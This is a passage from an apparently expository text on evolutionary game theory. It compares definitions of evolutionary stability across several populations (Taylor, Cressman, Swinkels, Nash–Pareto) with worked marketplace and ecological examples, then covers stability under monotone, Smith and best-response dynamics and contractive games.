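A strict equilibrium set is a set of Nash equilibria that allows for such drift. If one population switches to another best reply to an equilibrium in the set, the resulting state must also belong to the set. One such set consists of the states in which intruders stay away and any proportion of owners would yield. *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Population Games* (Balkenborg and Schlag, 1995) considers sets that small groups of mutants invade by entering both populations at once. It requires that selection drive out at least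 one group whenever the mutants' strategies lie outside the set. The sets that meet this condition are exactly the strict equilibrium sets.

Schlag and Balkenborg (2007) considered sets of rest points in which every connected piece contains a state where each population uses a single strategy. For a large class of processes, if such a set is asymptotically stable, it must be a strict equilibrium set.

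A small change to the territory game shows why the condition matters. Let an intruder earn 1 by staying away, 2 by entering if the owner yields and 0 by entering if the owner fights. An owner earns 4 if left alone, 2 by yielding to an intruder and 0 by fighting. Staying away is now a best reply only if at least half of owners would fight. When exactly half would, entering is also a best reply, but it leads out of the set of equilibria in which intruders stay away, so that set is not strict. Drift can lower the share of owners who would fight until entering earns more than staying away.

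Populations may still reach a state in which no intruder enters. If 10 per cent of intruders enter at first and 20 per cent of owners yield, then under the replicator dynamic entry dies out before most owners learn that fighting is a mistake, and only about 27 per cent of owners end up yielding. This final state is a Nash equilibrium and Lyapunov stable, but it is not an evolutionary equilibrium. The only evolutionary equilibrium is the strict Nash equilibrium, in which intruders enter and owners yield.

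### Cycles in response graphs

More recent work predicts behaviour from a preference graph, in which each node is a combination of pure strategies, one for each population. An arrow joins two nodes if they differ in only one population's strategy, and it points to the node that population prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. In the used-car market with online trade, the online corner is one sink equilibrium and the four offline corners together form another.

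*Preference graphs* (2025) reports that a face is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when no arrow leaves it. This condition restates Ritzberger and Weibull's test, except in how it treats ties. The paper also reports that where sink equilibria and Nash equilibria differ, sink equilibria appear to better predict where the replicator dynamic goes.

A sink equilibrium need not fill a whole face. Suppose two populations choose among A, B and C, arranged in a circle. Members of the first want to match their opponents, and members of the second want to be one step ahead. Whoever succeeds earns 1 and the other earns 0, but if the second population's choice is one step behind the first's, both earn −1. From (A, A), members of the second population gain by switching to B. From (A, B), members of the first gain by following them. The moves continue through (B, B), (B, C), (C,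 C) and (C, A) back to (A, A), and no arrow leads out of this cycle of six combinations.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a cycle of best replies with no arrows leading out is stable under both best-response and replicator dynamics. In the example, the replicator dynamic draws nearby paths to the six edges that join these combinations. No state on those edges is a Nash equilibrium. Equal shares of A, B and C are a Nash equilibrium, but the average payoff there is zero in both populations. On the cycle, the two populations' average payoffs always add up to 1, so populations that never settle down can do better than they would at equilibrium.

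### Games that defeat every process

Friedman's theorem does not guarantee that a process will lead to a Nash equilibrium, and it would be true even if no state attracted nearby states. A more sophisticated process might always lead to one.

Several results show that no process of certain kinds leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) counts work by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell from 2003 among the earliest. That work concerns uncoupled dynamics, in which each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. The replicator dynamic is uncoupled, since people can imitate successful buyers without knowing what sellers earn.

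Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a result by Hofbauer and Swinkels that comes closer to Friedman's setting. It covers processes that always move a population towards better replies, a requirement much like weak compatibility. For any one game with a single Nash equilibrium, a process of this kind can be designed to lead there. But there are families of such games in which any such process that varies continuously with the game fails to reach the equilibrium for some of the games, from a whole range of starting points.

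Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that the process respond to payoffs. They considered any process in which the current state alone determines the next, applied to a two-player game from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which each player has three strategies. The game's Nash equilibria form a closed six-sided loop. If every path converged to the loop in an orderly way, the process would deform the whole state space onto it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the state space does not, just as a rubber sheet stretched across a hoop cannot slide onto the rim without tearing. So if the loop attracts nearby states, some other states must stay away from it, and at least one of them is a rest point that is not Nash. Under a compatible process that meets the conditions of Friedman's theorem, this rest point cannot be an evolutionary equilibrium.

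"Orderly" here refers to the process's chain recurrent states, those it could return to with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. The theorem shows that the chain recurrent states of this game can never be exactly its Nash equilibria. A second theorem shows that in some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no process converges even to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than about 0.09 by switching. Small changes in payoffs do not remove the problem.

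Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress how much the exact version of the theorem depends on ties in the game and on this strict notion of convergence. In games without such ties, players can simply choose one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they must first find it, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same difficulty affects every process that converges to Nash equilibrium in all games. Under this conjecture, if the direction of each step were always easy to compute, equilibria would be easy to compute too, however many steps the process needed.

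No simple rule for adjusting play is certain to reach a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one and has more than three players. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when the number of players is large, a simple rule that uses chance reaches one in all but a tiny fraction of these games.

A straight move to an equilibrium also poorly describes how people respond to payoffs. When 90 per cent of used-car buyers inspect and 90 per cent of sellers are honest, honesty earns 0.8 more than cheating. But a straight path to the mixed equilibrium would require honest sellers to start cheating, which no compatible process allows.

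## Competing definitions of evolutionary stability for several populations

Friedman's ESS considers deviants in one population at a time, which is why the saddle in the marketplace example passes his test. If deviants enter several populations at once, residents may do better than the deviants in one population and worse in another, so a definition must specify whether this counts as resistance. Taylor proposed adding the payoff differences across populations in 1979, and Cressman proposed a weaker requirement in 1992, that the residents do better in at least one population.

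### Taylor's sum and Cressman's single population

Let s* be the state we want to test, and let s be a nearby state in which small groups of deviants have entered some or all of the populations. The residents' advantage in population k is

Rᵏ(s) = fᵏ(s*ᵏ, s) − fᵏ(sᵏ, s).

The first term is the average payoff of population k's residents in state s. The second is the average payoff of the whole population, including deviants. Rᵏ is therefore positive when the residents earn more than the deviants, and zero if population k has no deviants.

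- s* is a Taylor ESS if R¹(s) + R²(s) + … + Rᴷ(s) > 0 for every nearby state s other than s*.
- s* is a Cressman ESS if, for every nearby state s other than s*, Rᵏ(s) > 0 in at least one population k.

With one population, Taylor's and Cressman's definitions are both the ordinary ESS condition. With several, Taylor's is stricter than Cressman's, because a sum can be positive only if at least one of its terms is. Cressman's is in turn stricter than Friedman's. If deviants enter only population k, every other term is zero, so the residents of population k must do better. Friedman requires only this. Every Taylor or Cressman ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

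A Taylor ESS is an evolutionary equilibrium under the replicator dynamic for any number of populations and for linear or nonlinear payoffs. The proof extends the one for a single population, which used a product V that peaks at the ESS. We now multiply these products across all the populations, and the result grows at rate R¹ + … + Rᴷ. Taylor's condition makes this rate positive at every nearby state, so paths that start nearby converge to the ESS.

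### A family of two-population games

The marketplace example can show how far apart the definitions are. As before, x and y are the shares of buyers and sellers who choose East, minus one half. Suppose that the advantage of East over West is

−x + by for a buyer, and
cx − y for a seller.

The number b measures how strongly sellers attract buyers, and c how strongly buyers attract sellers. A negative value means that the first group repels the second. The even split is a Nash equilibrium for all values of b and c.

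Residents choose East half the time, while the buyer population as a whole chooses it with frequency ½ + x. The residents' advantage among buyers is therefore −x times the advantage of East, and the same reasoning applies to sellers:

R¹ = x² − bxy and R² = y² − cxy.

The even split passes Friedman's test for all values of b and c, because R¹ = x² when only buyers deviate and R² = y² when only sellers deviate, and both are positive.

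The sum in Taylor's test is x² − (b + c)xy + y². It is positive at every state other than the even split if and only if |b + c| < 2.

The even split fails Cressman's test if some other state has bxy ≥ x² and cxy ≥ y². Neither x nor y can be zero at such a state, because if one deviation were zero, the inequalities would make the other zero too. Multiplying the inequalities gives bc(xy)² ≥ (xy)², so bc ≥ 1. Conversely, if bc ≥ 1, both inequalities hold at any state with y = cx. The even split therefore passes if and only if bc < 1.

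To compare these results with the replicator dynamic, suppose that buyers adjust at m times the standard speed and sellers at n times. Near the even split,

dx/dt = m(−x + by)/4
dy/dt = n(cx − y)/4.

A linear system of two equations is stable when the sum of its diagonal coefficients is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the sum is −(m + n)/4, which is always negative, and the determinant is mn(1 − bc)/16. The even split is therefore stable when bc < 1, whatever the speeds m and n. When bc = 1, the Nash equilibria form a line, and none attracts all nearby points. In this family, Cressman's condition matches stability under the replicator dynamic, while Friedman's is too weak and Taylor's is too strong.

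| b | c | Friedman | Taylor | Cressman | Replicator dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Stable |
| 4 | −4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Stable |
| 4 | 0.2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Stable |
| 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Saddle |

In the third row, sellers strongly attract buyers, but buyers hardly attract sellers. Suppose that 51 per cent of each population starts in East. Buyers follow the extra sellers, and after about 5.4 units of time about 52.2 per cent of buyers are in East, while the sellers' share there has fallen to about 50.6 per cent. The buyers then drift back too, and after 100 units they are within about 0.2 percentage points of the even split. Taylor's test fails because the buyers first move away from the even split. When x = y, the residents' advantage is −3x² among buyers and 0.8x² among sellers, so the sum is negative.

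Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, give a similar example, corresponding to b = −4 and c ≈ 9.3. The state is stable and passes Cressman's test but fails Taylor's. They also consider a third definition, which requires residents to do better than deviants in both populations whenever both contain deviants. In the marketplace family, the even split meets this definition only if b = c = 0, meaning that neither population affects the other's choice.

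Ecologists use a version of this model for species that share two habitats. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in the handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory*, analyse two species whose members do worse as more of either species live in their habitat. Suppose the habitats are identical and the species equally numerous. A member of the second species harms members of the first α times as much as a member of their own species does, and a member of the first harms members of the second β times as much as a member of their own species does. Then b = −α and c = −β, so the even split is a Cressman ESS if αβ < 1. If α = β = 2, the even split is unstable, and each species ends up with a habitat to itself.

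Ecologists call a distribution "ideal free" if no individual would gain by moving. Cressman and Apaloo report that some authors apply this term to every equilibrium in which both species use both habitats, while others reserve it for those that are also Cressman ESSs.

Cressman's condition is not necessary for stability in general. A state can be stable even if extra users of a strategy raise its payoff in their own population, as in the earlier example with advantages ½x − 3y and 3x − y. That state fails all these tests, yet paths spiral into it when both populations adjust at the standard speed. But if the first population adjusts more than twice as fast as the second, the paths spiral outwards. When two populations have two strategies each and use them all, a state is stable at every combination of speeds exactly when it meets Cressman's condition, apart from borderline cases.

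### Separate strategies and separate units

Like Friedman's theorem, these definitions allow each population its own strategies, because each Rᵏ compares members of population k only with one another.

However, Taylor's definition adds one population's payoffs to another's. This may make sense if all payoffs are sums of money, but it is harder to justify if they represent buyers' and sellers' satisfaction. Changing the unit of one population's payoffs doesn't affect comparisons within that population, but it can change the sign of the sum. Sandholm notes that doubling one population's payoffs may change which states are Taylor ESSs, though it never changes the Nash equilibria or the Cressman ESSs.

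Take the marketplaces with b = c = 0.9. The even split is a Taylor ESS, since b + c = 1.8. If we now triple the sellers' payoffs, the sum becomes

x² − 3.6xy + 3y²,

which is negative when x = 1.8y. The even split is no longer a Taylor ESS, although every seller still prefers the same marketplace as before in every state.

A change of units can also make a state pass. With b = 4 and c = 0.2, multiplying the sellers' payoffs by 20 turns the sum into

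x² − 8xy + 20y² = (x − 4y)² + 4y²,

which is always positive away from the even split. This is an instance of a general result of Cressman's, which Dubey and colleagues restate. With two populations and linear payoffs, a state in which every strategy is in use is a Cressman ESS if and only if some positive weight r makes R¹ + rR² positive at every other state. In other words, a Cressman ESS of this kind is a Taylor ESS in suitable units. The weight also gives a direct proof of stability. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two populations' products from the proof for Taylor's condition. Then V₁ · V₂ʳ rises along every path on which all strategies are in use, so all these paths converge to the state.

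Payoffs are no longer linear if more than two individuals meet at a time. Dubey and colleagues give an example with groups of three in which no single weight works for the whole state space. The state is still stable, and they conjecture that every such Cressman ESS is stable. If each population has two strategies, the conjecture follows from the linear approximation used above, except in borderline cases. The conjecture remains open for more strategies.

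### Uniform and mixed populations

The original ESS describes a monomorphic population, whose residents all use the same, possibly mixed, strategy. The replicator dynamic describes a polymorphic one, whose members use different pure strategies. This difference does not matter in a single population with random pairwise meetings, but with several populations the two models can require different definitions of evolutionary stability.

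In the monomorphic model with two populations, let ε₁ and ε₂ be the shares of mutants. If D₁ and D₂ are the mutants' payoffs minus the residents' payoffs in the two populations, then

dε₁/dt = ε₁(1 − ε₁)D₁ and dε₂/dt = ε₂(1 − ε₂)D₂.

Cressman proved in 1992 that both groups of mutants die out, whatever strategies they use, if and only if the residents' state meets his condition. Sandholm therefore regards the Cressman ESS as the proper extension of Maynard Smith and Price's idea to several populations, but considers the Taylor ESS more useful for polymorphic populations.

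The difference doesn't matter much for two populations with linear payoffs, because a Cressman ESS is stable in both models. With three populations, a Cressman ESS may be stable only in the monomorphic model.

Suppose that three species each divide themselves between two lakes. Members of a species get in one another's way, and members of one other species are three times as much of a nuisance. Species 3 bothers species 1, species 1 bothers species 2, and species 2 bothers species 3. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the shares in the first lake minus one half, that lake's advantage is

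−z₁ − 3z₃ for species 1,
−z₂ − 3z₁ for species 2, and
−z₃ − 3z₂ for species 3.

The even split is a Cressman ESS. The residents' advantage in species 1 is z₁² + 3z₁z₃, so if species 1 deviates from the even split and its residents do no better, species 3 must deviate in the opposite direction. If residents did no better in any species, every two species would have to deviate in opposite directions, which is impossible because there are three species and only two directions.

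Nevertheless, the even split is unstable under the replicator dynamic. One eigenvalue is −1, but the other two are about 0.125 ± 0.65i, so nearby paths spiral outwards, and a small deviation more than triples with each turn. The even split is the only Nash equilibrium, so by Friedman's theorem this game has no evolutionary equilibrium under the replicator dynamic.

The monomorphic model rules out this spiral because each group of mutants deviates in one fixed direction. At least one species must deviate in the same direction as the species that bothers it, or be bothered by a species that does not deviate, so its mutants earn less than its residents and die out. The mutants in the next species then lose any advantage they had and die out too. In the polymorphic model, a species that starts with too many members in the first lake can later have too many in the second, and these reversals keep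 the spiral going.

Taylor's condition gives the right answer here. If species 1 deviates by +1, species 2 by −1 and species 3 not at all, the sum of the residents' advantages is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the even split is not a Taylor ESS. If we replace the 3 in the payoffs with any positive number k, the even split is a Taylor ESS when k is below 2, which is also when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. It is a Cressman ESS for every positive k.

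For this reason, Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, distinguish the N-species ESS from what they call RL-stability. The N-species ESS is Cressman's condition for any number of species, and it implies stability only in the monomorphic model. RL-stability implies that all paths converge to the state in both the monomorphic and polymorphic models, with or without mutations.

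### Entrants who choose best replies

Swinkels's *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants* (1992) instead restricts the entrants that a population must resist. In economic settings, a new firm or trader may experiment but is unlikely to persist with an obvious mistake. Swinkels therefore considers only entrants whose strategies are best replies to the situation after they have entered.

For a single state s*, suppose that entrants make up a small share ε of every population and that those in population k use strategy yᵏ. The new state is

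s = (1 − ε)s* + εy.

The entrants are a threat if, in every population k, yᵏ is a best reply to s. The state s* meets the definition if no entrants are a threat when ε is small enough. Swinkels also applies the idea to sets of equilibria.

Every Cressman ESS passes Swinkels's test. If the entrants choose best replies in every population, the residents can't do better than them in any population, which contradicts Cressman's condition. In the marketplace family the two tests agree, because the even split passes Swinkels's only when bc < 1. When b = c = 2, for example, a group of buyers and sellers who all choose East make East the better choice for both, so they are choosing best replies. When b = 4 and c = 0.2, East would be the better choice for the buyers in such a group, but the sellers would do better in West.

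The restriction does not solve the problem when there are three populations. The even split between the two lakes is unstable under the replicator dynamic, but it is a Cressman ESS and so also passes Swinkels's test.

### Should mixed equilibria count?

When populations play only each other, every ESS in Friedman's sense is a strict Nash equilibrium. The same must be true of every Taylor or Cressman ESS, because both definitions are stricter than Friedman's.

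Conversely, at a strict equilibrium every alternative earns strictly less, and this stays true at nearby states. Rᵏ is then positive in every population that has deviants, so the sum is positive and s* is a Taylor ESS. Tu and Juang note in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) that this equivalence holds for any number of populations. The choice of definition matters again in their model, in which individuals inherit preferences instead of strategies.

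None of these definitions can therefore accept the mixed equilibrium of the used-car market. Hofbauer and Sigmund proposed the Nash–Pareto pair for such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium between two populations from which no joint deviation can benefit one side without hurting the other. More precisely, consider any state s whose deviants in both populations do as well as residents against the equilibrium. Then

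- if R¹(s) < 0, then R²(s) > 0, and
- if R²(s) < 0, then R¹(s) > 0.

In the used-car market, let x and y be the deviations from one half in the shares of inspectors and honest sellers. Inspecting has an advantage of −2y and honesty an advantage of 2x, so

R¹ = 2xy and R² = −2xy.

Whenever deviants on one side of the market gain, those on the other side lose, so the centre is a Nash–Pareto pair. But if only buyers deviate, y = 0 and both numbers are zero, so the centre is not a Cressman ESS. It does pass Swinkels's test. If buyer entrants inspected more often than residents, seller entrants would have to be honest, but then the buyers would do better not to inspect. The other combinations of entrants fail in the same way.

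In two-population hawk-dove, by contrast, R¹ and R² are both 2xy. If the share of hawks rises in one population and falls in the other, deviants in both populations gain, so the mixed equilibrium is not a Nash–Pareto pair. It also fails Swinkels's test, because hawks who enter one population and doves who enter the other all play best replies.

Researchers disagree about whether excluding mixed equilibria is a fault in the definition. Cressman and Apaloo call it "unsatisfactory" that only pure states qualify, but they also point out that excluding mixed equilibria makes the static test agree with stability under the replicator dynamic.

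Dubey and colleagues distinguish two readings of Cressman's condition. The "face-value" reading follows the definition in allowing deviants to enter just one population, so it excludes mixed equilibria. The "simultaneous deviation" reading covers only cases in which both populations have deviants. The centre of the used-car market qualifies under this reading, because one of R¹ and R² is always positive when neither x nor y is zero. Dubey and colleagues defend this reading by arguing that a mixed state may be stable under another process, such as the payoff-adjusted replicator dynamic.

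But ignoring deviations by only one side is hard to justify. A few used-car buyers can stop inspecting without any seller changing behaviour at the same time, and such changes start the cycles.

The second reading also admits some pure states that don't attract nearby paths, as an example from Dubey and colleagues shows. Suppose members of two populations choose between A and B, and A's advantage over B in each population equals the share of the other population using B. If everyone uses A and deviants enter both populations, the residents do better in both, so the state qualifies. Under the replicator dynamic, however, the ratio between the two populations' shares of A stays constant. If A starts at 90 per cent in the first population and 80 per cent in the second, it takes over the first but rises only to about 89 per cent in the second, because B does as well as A there once everyone in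 the first population uses A.

Excluding mixed equilibria is therefore correct as a prediction about the standard replicator dynamic, but it treats the used-car market and two-population hawk-dove alike. Some compatible processes make the centre of the used-car market attract nearby paths, while none can do so for the mixed equilibrium in two-population hawk-dove. The Nash–Pareto pair distinguishes the two games, but it is too permissive to be a general definition of an ESS. It allows ties on both sides, so every state qualifies if payoffs are constant.

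### Strategies on a continuous scale

Many strategies are quantities, such as a price or the length of a moth's tongue. When strategies vary continuously, a strict Nash equilibrium may fail to attract nearby populations, even without own-population effects.

Suppose that moths feed from deep flowers and pollinate them. Let x be the moths' tongue length and y the flowers' depth, both measured from their equilibrium values. A moth with tongue length x′ and a flower with depth y′ earn

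−½x′² + bx′y and −½y′² + cy′x.

The best tongue length is *b* times *y*, and the best flower depth is *c* times *x*. If both populations are at zero, zero is the only best reply for each, so (0, 0) is a strict Nash equilibrium for any *b* and *c*.

Now suppose that every moth has the same tongue length and every flower the same depth, and that each population changes by small mutations in whichever direction raises payoffs, a process biologists call adaptive dynamics. The payoff gradients are −x + by for moths and cx − y for flowers, the same expressions as the payoff advantages in the marketplace family. The equilibrium is therefore stable if bc < 1, whatever the relative speeds of the two populations. If b = c = 2, a small increase in both traits makes an even larger increase worthwhile, so both traits keep growing in an arms race.

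A stronger condition is necessary if each population contains a range of trait values and the replicator dynamic acts on their shares. Cressman and Apaloo show that a strict equilibrium then attracts nearby populations only if, for every nearby pair of uniform populations, the equilibrium strategy does better than the current one in at least one of the two. For moths and flowers, this requires ½x² > bxy or ½y² > cxy at every nearby state, which holds when bc < ¼.

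When b = c = 0.8, the equilibrium meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. If both populations are a small distance u from the equilibrium, every individual earns 0.3u². A mutant with the equilibrium trait would earn zero, so it could not invade. But the best trait value is 0.8u, so a series of small mutations would still bring both populations back.

Cressman and Apaloo connect these conditions through p, the share of each population that already uses the equilibrium strategy. They require this strategy to do better than the average in at least one population, whatever nearby strategies the other individuals use. For moths and flowers, it does so if bc < 1/[4(1 − p)²]. This is the condition for the replicator dynamic, bc < ¼, when p is close to zero, and the condition for small mutations, bc < 1, when p is one half. Similar results hold when each individual has several traits.

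## Which adjustment processes preserve the results

Most of the results so far on the stability of an ESS concern the replicator dynamic. For other processes, Friedman showed that a stable state must be Nash under every Lipschitz process that is weak compatible, but that some order compatible processes lead away from an ESS. Later economists proposed other classes of process, several of which allow people to take up a strategy that nobody is using.

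### Three restrictions on growth

In 1992 Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang studied monotone processes, in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. In 1996 Reinoud Joosten defined sign-compatible processes, in which a strategy gains share if it earns more than its population's average and loses share if it earns less, much as under Ritzberger and Weibull's payoff-positive processes. Swinkels's myopic adjustment (1993) requires only that each population move towards a better reply to the current state. Sandholm later called a condition of this kind positive correlation. It requires that Σ fᵢFᵢ > 0 whenever a population is moving, where fᵢ is the payoff of strategy i and Fᵢ is the rate at which its share changes. Sandholm explains the name by noting that the changes add up to zero, so the sum is proportional to the covariance between payoffs and changes.

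In the earlier example, three strategies have population shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and earn 5, 4 and 0, so the average payoff is 3.

| Growth rates of strategies 1, 2, 3 | Monotone? | Sign-compatible? | Positively correlated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8, −0.2, −5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1, 2, −4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −5, 4, −3⅓ | No | No | Yes |

The first row shows the replicator dynamic. In the second row, strategy 2 shrinks although it earns more than the average. In the third row, strategy 2 grows faster than strategy 1 although it earns less. In the last row, the highest-earning strategy shrinks.

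Under monotone and sign-compatible processes, a rest point must be Nash even if it is only Lyapunov stable. Section 3's argument from ranked gains covers monotone processes. The argument for the replicator dynamic also works for sign-compatible processes, with one change. Once a few people adopt the better unused strategy, its share need not grow exponentially, but it cannot level off while the strategy earns more than the average, so the population must still move away from the rest point.

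Positive correlation is too weak to guarantee that every Lyapunov stable state is a Nash equilibrium. Friedman's weak compatibility also requires a population to move whenever its strategies in use earn different payoffs. Positive correlation and Joosten's restatement of weak compatibility, Σ fᵢFᵢ ≥ 0, both omit this requirement, so they allow a process that never moves. Every state is then Lyapunov stable, including universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

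Friedman's theorem still holds, because it concerns states that attract all nearby states, and a frozen process has no such states. The index proof given earlier used only the fact that the inner product is never negative, so it shows that every evolutionary equilibrium is Nash under any Lipschitz process that meets Joosten's weaker condition.

### When every rest point is Nash

Sandholm pairs positive correlation with a second condition, Nash stationarity, which requires the rest points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. This rules out the frozen process. It also rules out the replicator dynamic and every other process based purely on imitation, since a population that uses a single strategy has no other to copy and stays at rest even if another would do better.

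Processes that meet both conditions let people evaluate strategies directly. In the Smith dynamic, which the transport researcher Michael Smith proposed in 1984 for drivers choosing routes, each person occasionally considers another strategy at random. If it earns more, the person switches with a probability proportional to the difference. The flow from strategy i to a better strategy j is sᵢ(fⱼ − fᵢ), and each person who switches contributes fⱼ − fᵢ to the inner product. Adding up all the flows gives

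Σ fᵢFᵢ = Σ sᵢ(fⱼ − fᵢ)²,

where the right-hand sum runs over every strategy i and every strategy j that earns more than i. The sum is zero only if nobody has a better alternative, so the population is at rest only at a Nash equilibrium.

In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, people compare the payoff of the strategy they are considering with the population's average payoff instead of their own payoff. Its equation is that of the comparison process in the index proof, without the denominator. Both this dynamic and the best-response dynamic have only Nash equilibria as rest points.

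A little direct evaluation is enough. Suppose that people in the prisoner's dilemma imitate others 99 per cent of the time and otherwise consider a strategy at random. If q is the share of defectors,

dq/dt = (0.99q + 0.01)(1 − q)(2 − q).

A population of cooperators is no longer at rest. Defection appears without any outside shock, and defectors become the majority after about 2.5 units of time.

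Under Nash stationarity, Friedman's conclusion is true by assumption, because a stable state is a rest point and every rest point is Nash. But Nash stationarity doesn't guarantee that a strategy disappears if it always earns less than some other strategy, because a population that never comes to rest may keep using it. Monotone processes do eliminate such dominated strategies, provided that all strategies are present at the start. If strategy j always beats strategy i, the ratio sᵢ/sⱼ shrinks at a rate that never falls below some positive number. Sandholm cites a 2007 result that every continuous process that is not purely imitative lets dominated strategies survive in some games.

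The table below compares the classes. "Stable" means asymptotically stable, and the last column refers to one population. The next sections define the subclasses in the final row.

| Process | Is every rest point Nash? | Must a stable state be Nash? | Is a regular ESS stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | No | Yes | Yes if smooth, except in degenerate cases |
| Sign-compatible | No | Yes | Yes if smooth, except in degenerate cases |
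| Myopic adjustment or positive correlation alone | No | Yes, if Lipschitz | Not always |
| Positive correlation and Nash stationarity | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Impartial pairwise comparison, separable excess payoff, best response | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why smooth imitation behaves like the replicator dynamic

Cressman proved in 1997 that smooth monotone processes have the same linear approximation as the replicator process, apart from speed. Monotonicity alone restricts only the order of growth rates, but smoothness makes this restriction much stronger.

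Suppose that all strategies are in use at an equilibrium. Near it, the states at which strategies 1 and 2 earn the same payoff form a surface. Monotonicity requires their growth rates to be equal there too. Because the payoff difference and the growth-rate difference are both zero on the surface, one is a constant multiple of the other to a first approximation. The same holds for every pair of strategies. At a regular ESS the multiple must be the same for all pairs, because the difference between strategies 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Near such an equilibrium, monotone processes can therefore differ only in speed, to a first approximation. A similar argument works for smooth sign-compatible processes.

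If the common speed is positive, a regular ESS is stable. If it is zero, as when growth rates respond to the cube of payoff differences, the linear approximation does not determine stability. Strategies unused at the ESS add further eigenvalues, as under the replicator dynamic. At a regular ESS, these are negative except in degenerate cases.

### A Lyapunov argument for best responses

Cressman's method does not apply to the Smith, Brown–von Neumann–Nash or best-response dynamics, because none of them is smooth. In 2010 Sandholm proved that a regular ESS is still asymptotically stable under all three by finding, for each one, a function that decreases along nearby paths.

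The best-response case is the simplest. Let payoffs be linear, f = As, where A is the payoff table, and let every strategy be in use at the ESS. If b is the state in which everyone plays the current best reply, the population moves according to

ds/dt = b − s.

Let W be the amount by which the best reply beats the population's average payoff:

W = (b − s)·f.

W is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. While the best reply stays the same, the product rule gives

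dW/dt = (b − s)·(df/dt) − (ds/dt)·f.

Write z for the direction of motion, b − s. Payoffs change at rate Az, so the first term is z·Az. The second term is (b − s)·f, which is W itself. Therefore

dW/dt = z·Az − W.

At a regular ESS with every strategy in use, z·Az is negative for every shift of shares z, so W falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. When a new best reply takes over, it earns the same as the old one at that moment, so W does not jump. If the tie lasts and people split between several best replies, the same calculation applies to the mixture. W therefore falls to zero, and the population converges to the game's only Nash equilibrium. Since W never rises, paths that start close to the equilibrium also stay close to it.

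The distance function used earlier for best responses in matching pennies is this same W, summed over the two populations. In that game the first term is zero, so W falls in proportion to e⁻ᵗ.

With nonlinear payoffs, the argument works near the ESS, where the effects of shares on payoffs are almost constant. If the ESS leaves some strategies unused, the proof needs one more step. Close to the ESS, those strategies earn less than the ones it uses, so their users switch away and nobody replaces them. They can still raise W, but only in proportion to their total share. Sandholm adds a large multiple of that share to W, and the new function always falls.

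For the Smith dynamic, the corresponding function replaces W with half the sum of sᵢ(fⱼ − fᵢ)² over all pairs in which strategy j earns more than strategy i. The proof extends to other pairwise comparison processes if they are "impartial", meaning that the rate of switching to j depends on the gain in payoff but not on which strategy the person is leaving. Without this restriction, users of a good strategy might leave it more readily than users of a bad one leave theirs. For processes based on the average payoff, the rate of switching to j must depend only on how far j's payoff exceeds the average, a condition Sandholm calls separability.

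Whether these theorems cover every ESS, regular or not, was an open question when Sandholm published them. With two strategies the answer is yes.

### Several populations and strict equilibria

The theorems carry over to several populations if the state is a regular Taylor ESS, which must meet Taylor and Jonker's two requirements for all populations together. Sandholm lets each population use a different rule from the same class, which weakens the objection that Taylor's sum depends on units. Multiplying one population's payoffs by 20 leaves its best replies unchanged, and under pairwise comparison it is equivalent to changing how strongly that population responds to payoff differences. In the marketplace example with b = 4 and c = 0.2, the even split is a Taylor ESS only after such a change of units, but it is stable under the best-response and Smith dynamics in the original units too.

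Strict equilibria, which are ESSs for any number of populations, are stable under much weaker conditions. *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2012) requires only that the correlation between payoffs and changes stay above some positive number near the equilibrium whenever a population is moving. The equilibrium is then Lyapunov stable, and asymptotically stable if no other rest points are nearby.

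The equilibrium strategy may even lose share for a while. Suppose that when everyone uses strategy 1, it earns 5 and strategies 2 and 3 would earn 4 and 0. The proof uses the average loss from not playing strategy 1, calculated at these payoffs:

L = s₂ + 5s₃.

If the shares change in the proportions −1, +2 and −1, strategy 1 declines but L falls by 3, because strategy 3, the worst strategy, is disappearing. This cannot continue once strategy 3 has gone. Under positive correlation, people must then move from strategy 2 to strategy 1.

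### Contractive games

The Lyapunov argument for best responses used the ESS only to make z·Az negative. With linear payoffs and every strategy in use at the ESS, this holds throughout the state space. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, studied all games with this property, including those with nonlinear payoffs or several populations. They called them stable games, and Sandholm later renamed them contractive games. A game is contractive if, for any two states s and t,

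Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)[fᵢ(t) − fᵢ(s)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all strategies in all populations. Strategies that gain users on the way from s to t lose payoff relative to those that lose users. If the sum is always negative when s and t differ, the game is strictly contractive and has a single Nash equilibrium.

Road networks on which traffic causes delays are a standard example. Rock-paper-scissors is strictly contractive if a win adds more than a loss subtracts, and borderline if the two are equal. Wars of attrition, in which two rivals wait for a prize until one gives up, are also contractive.

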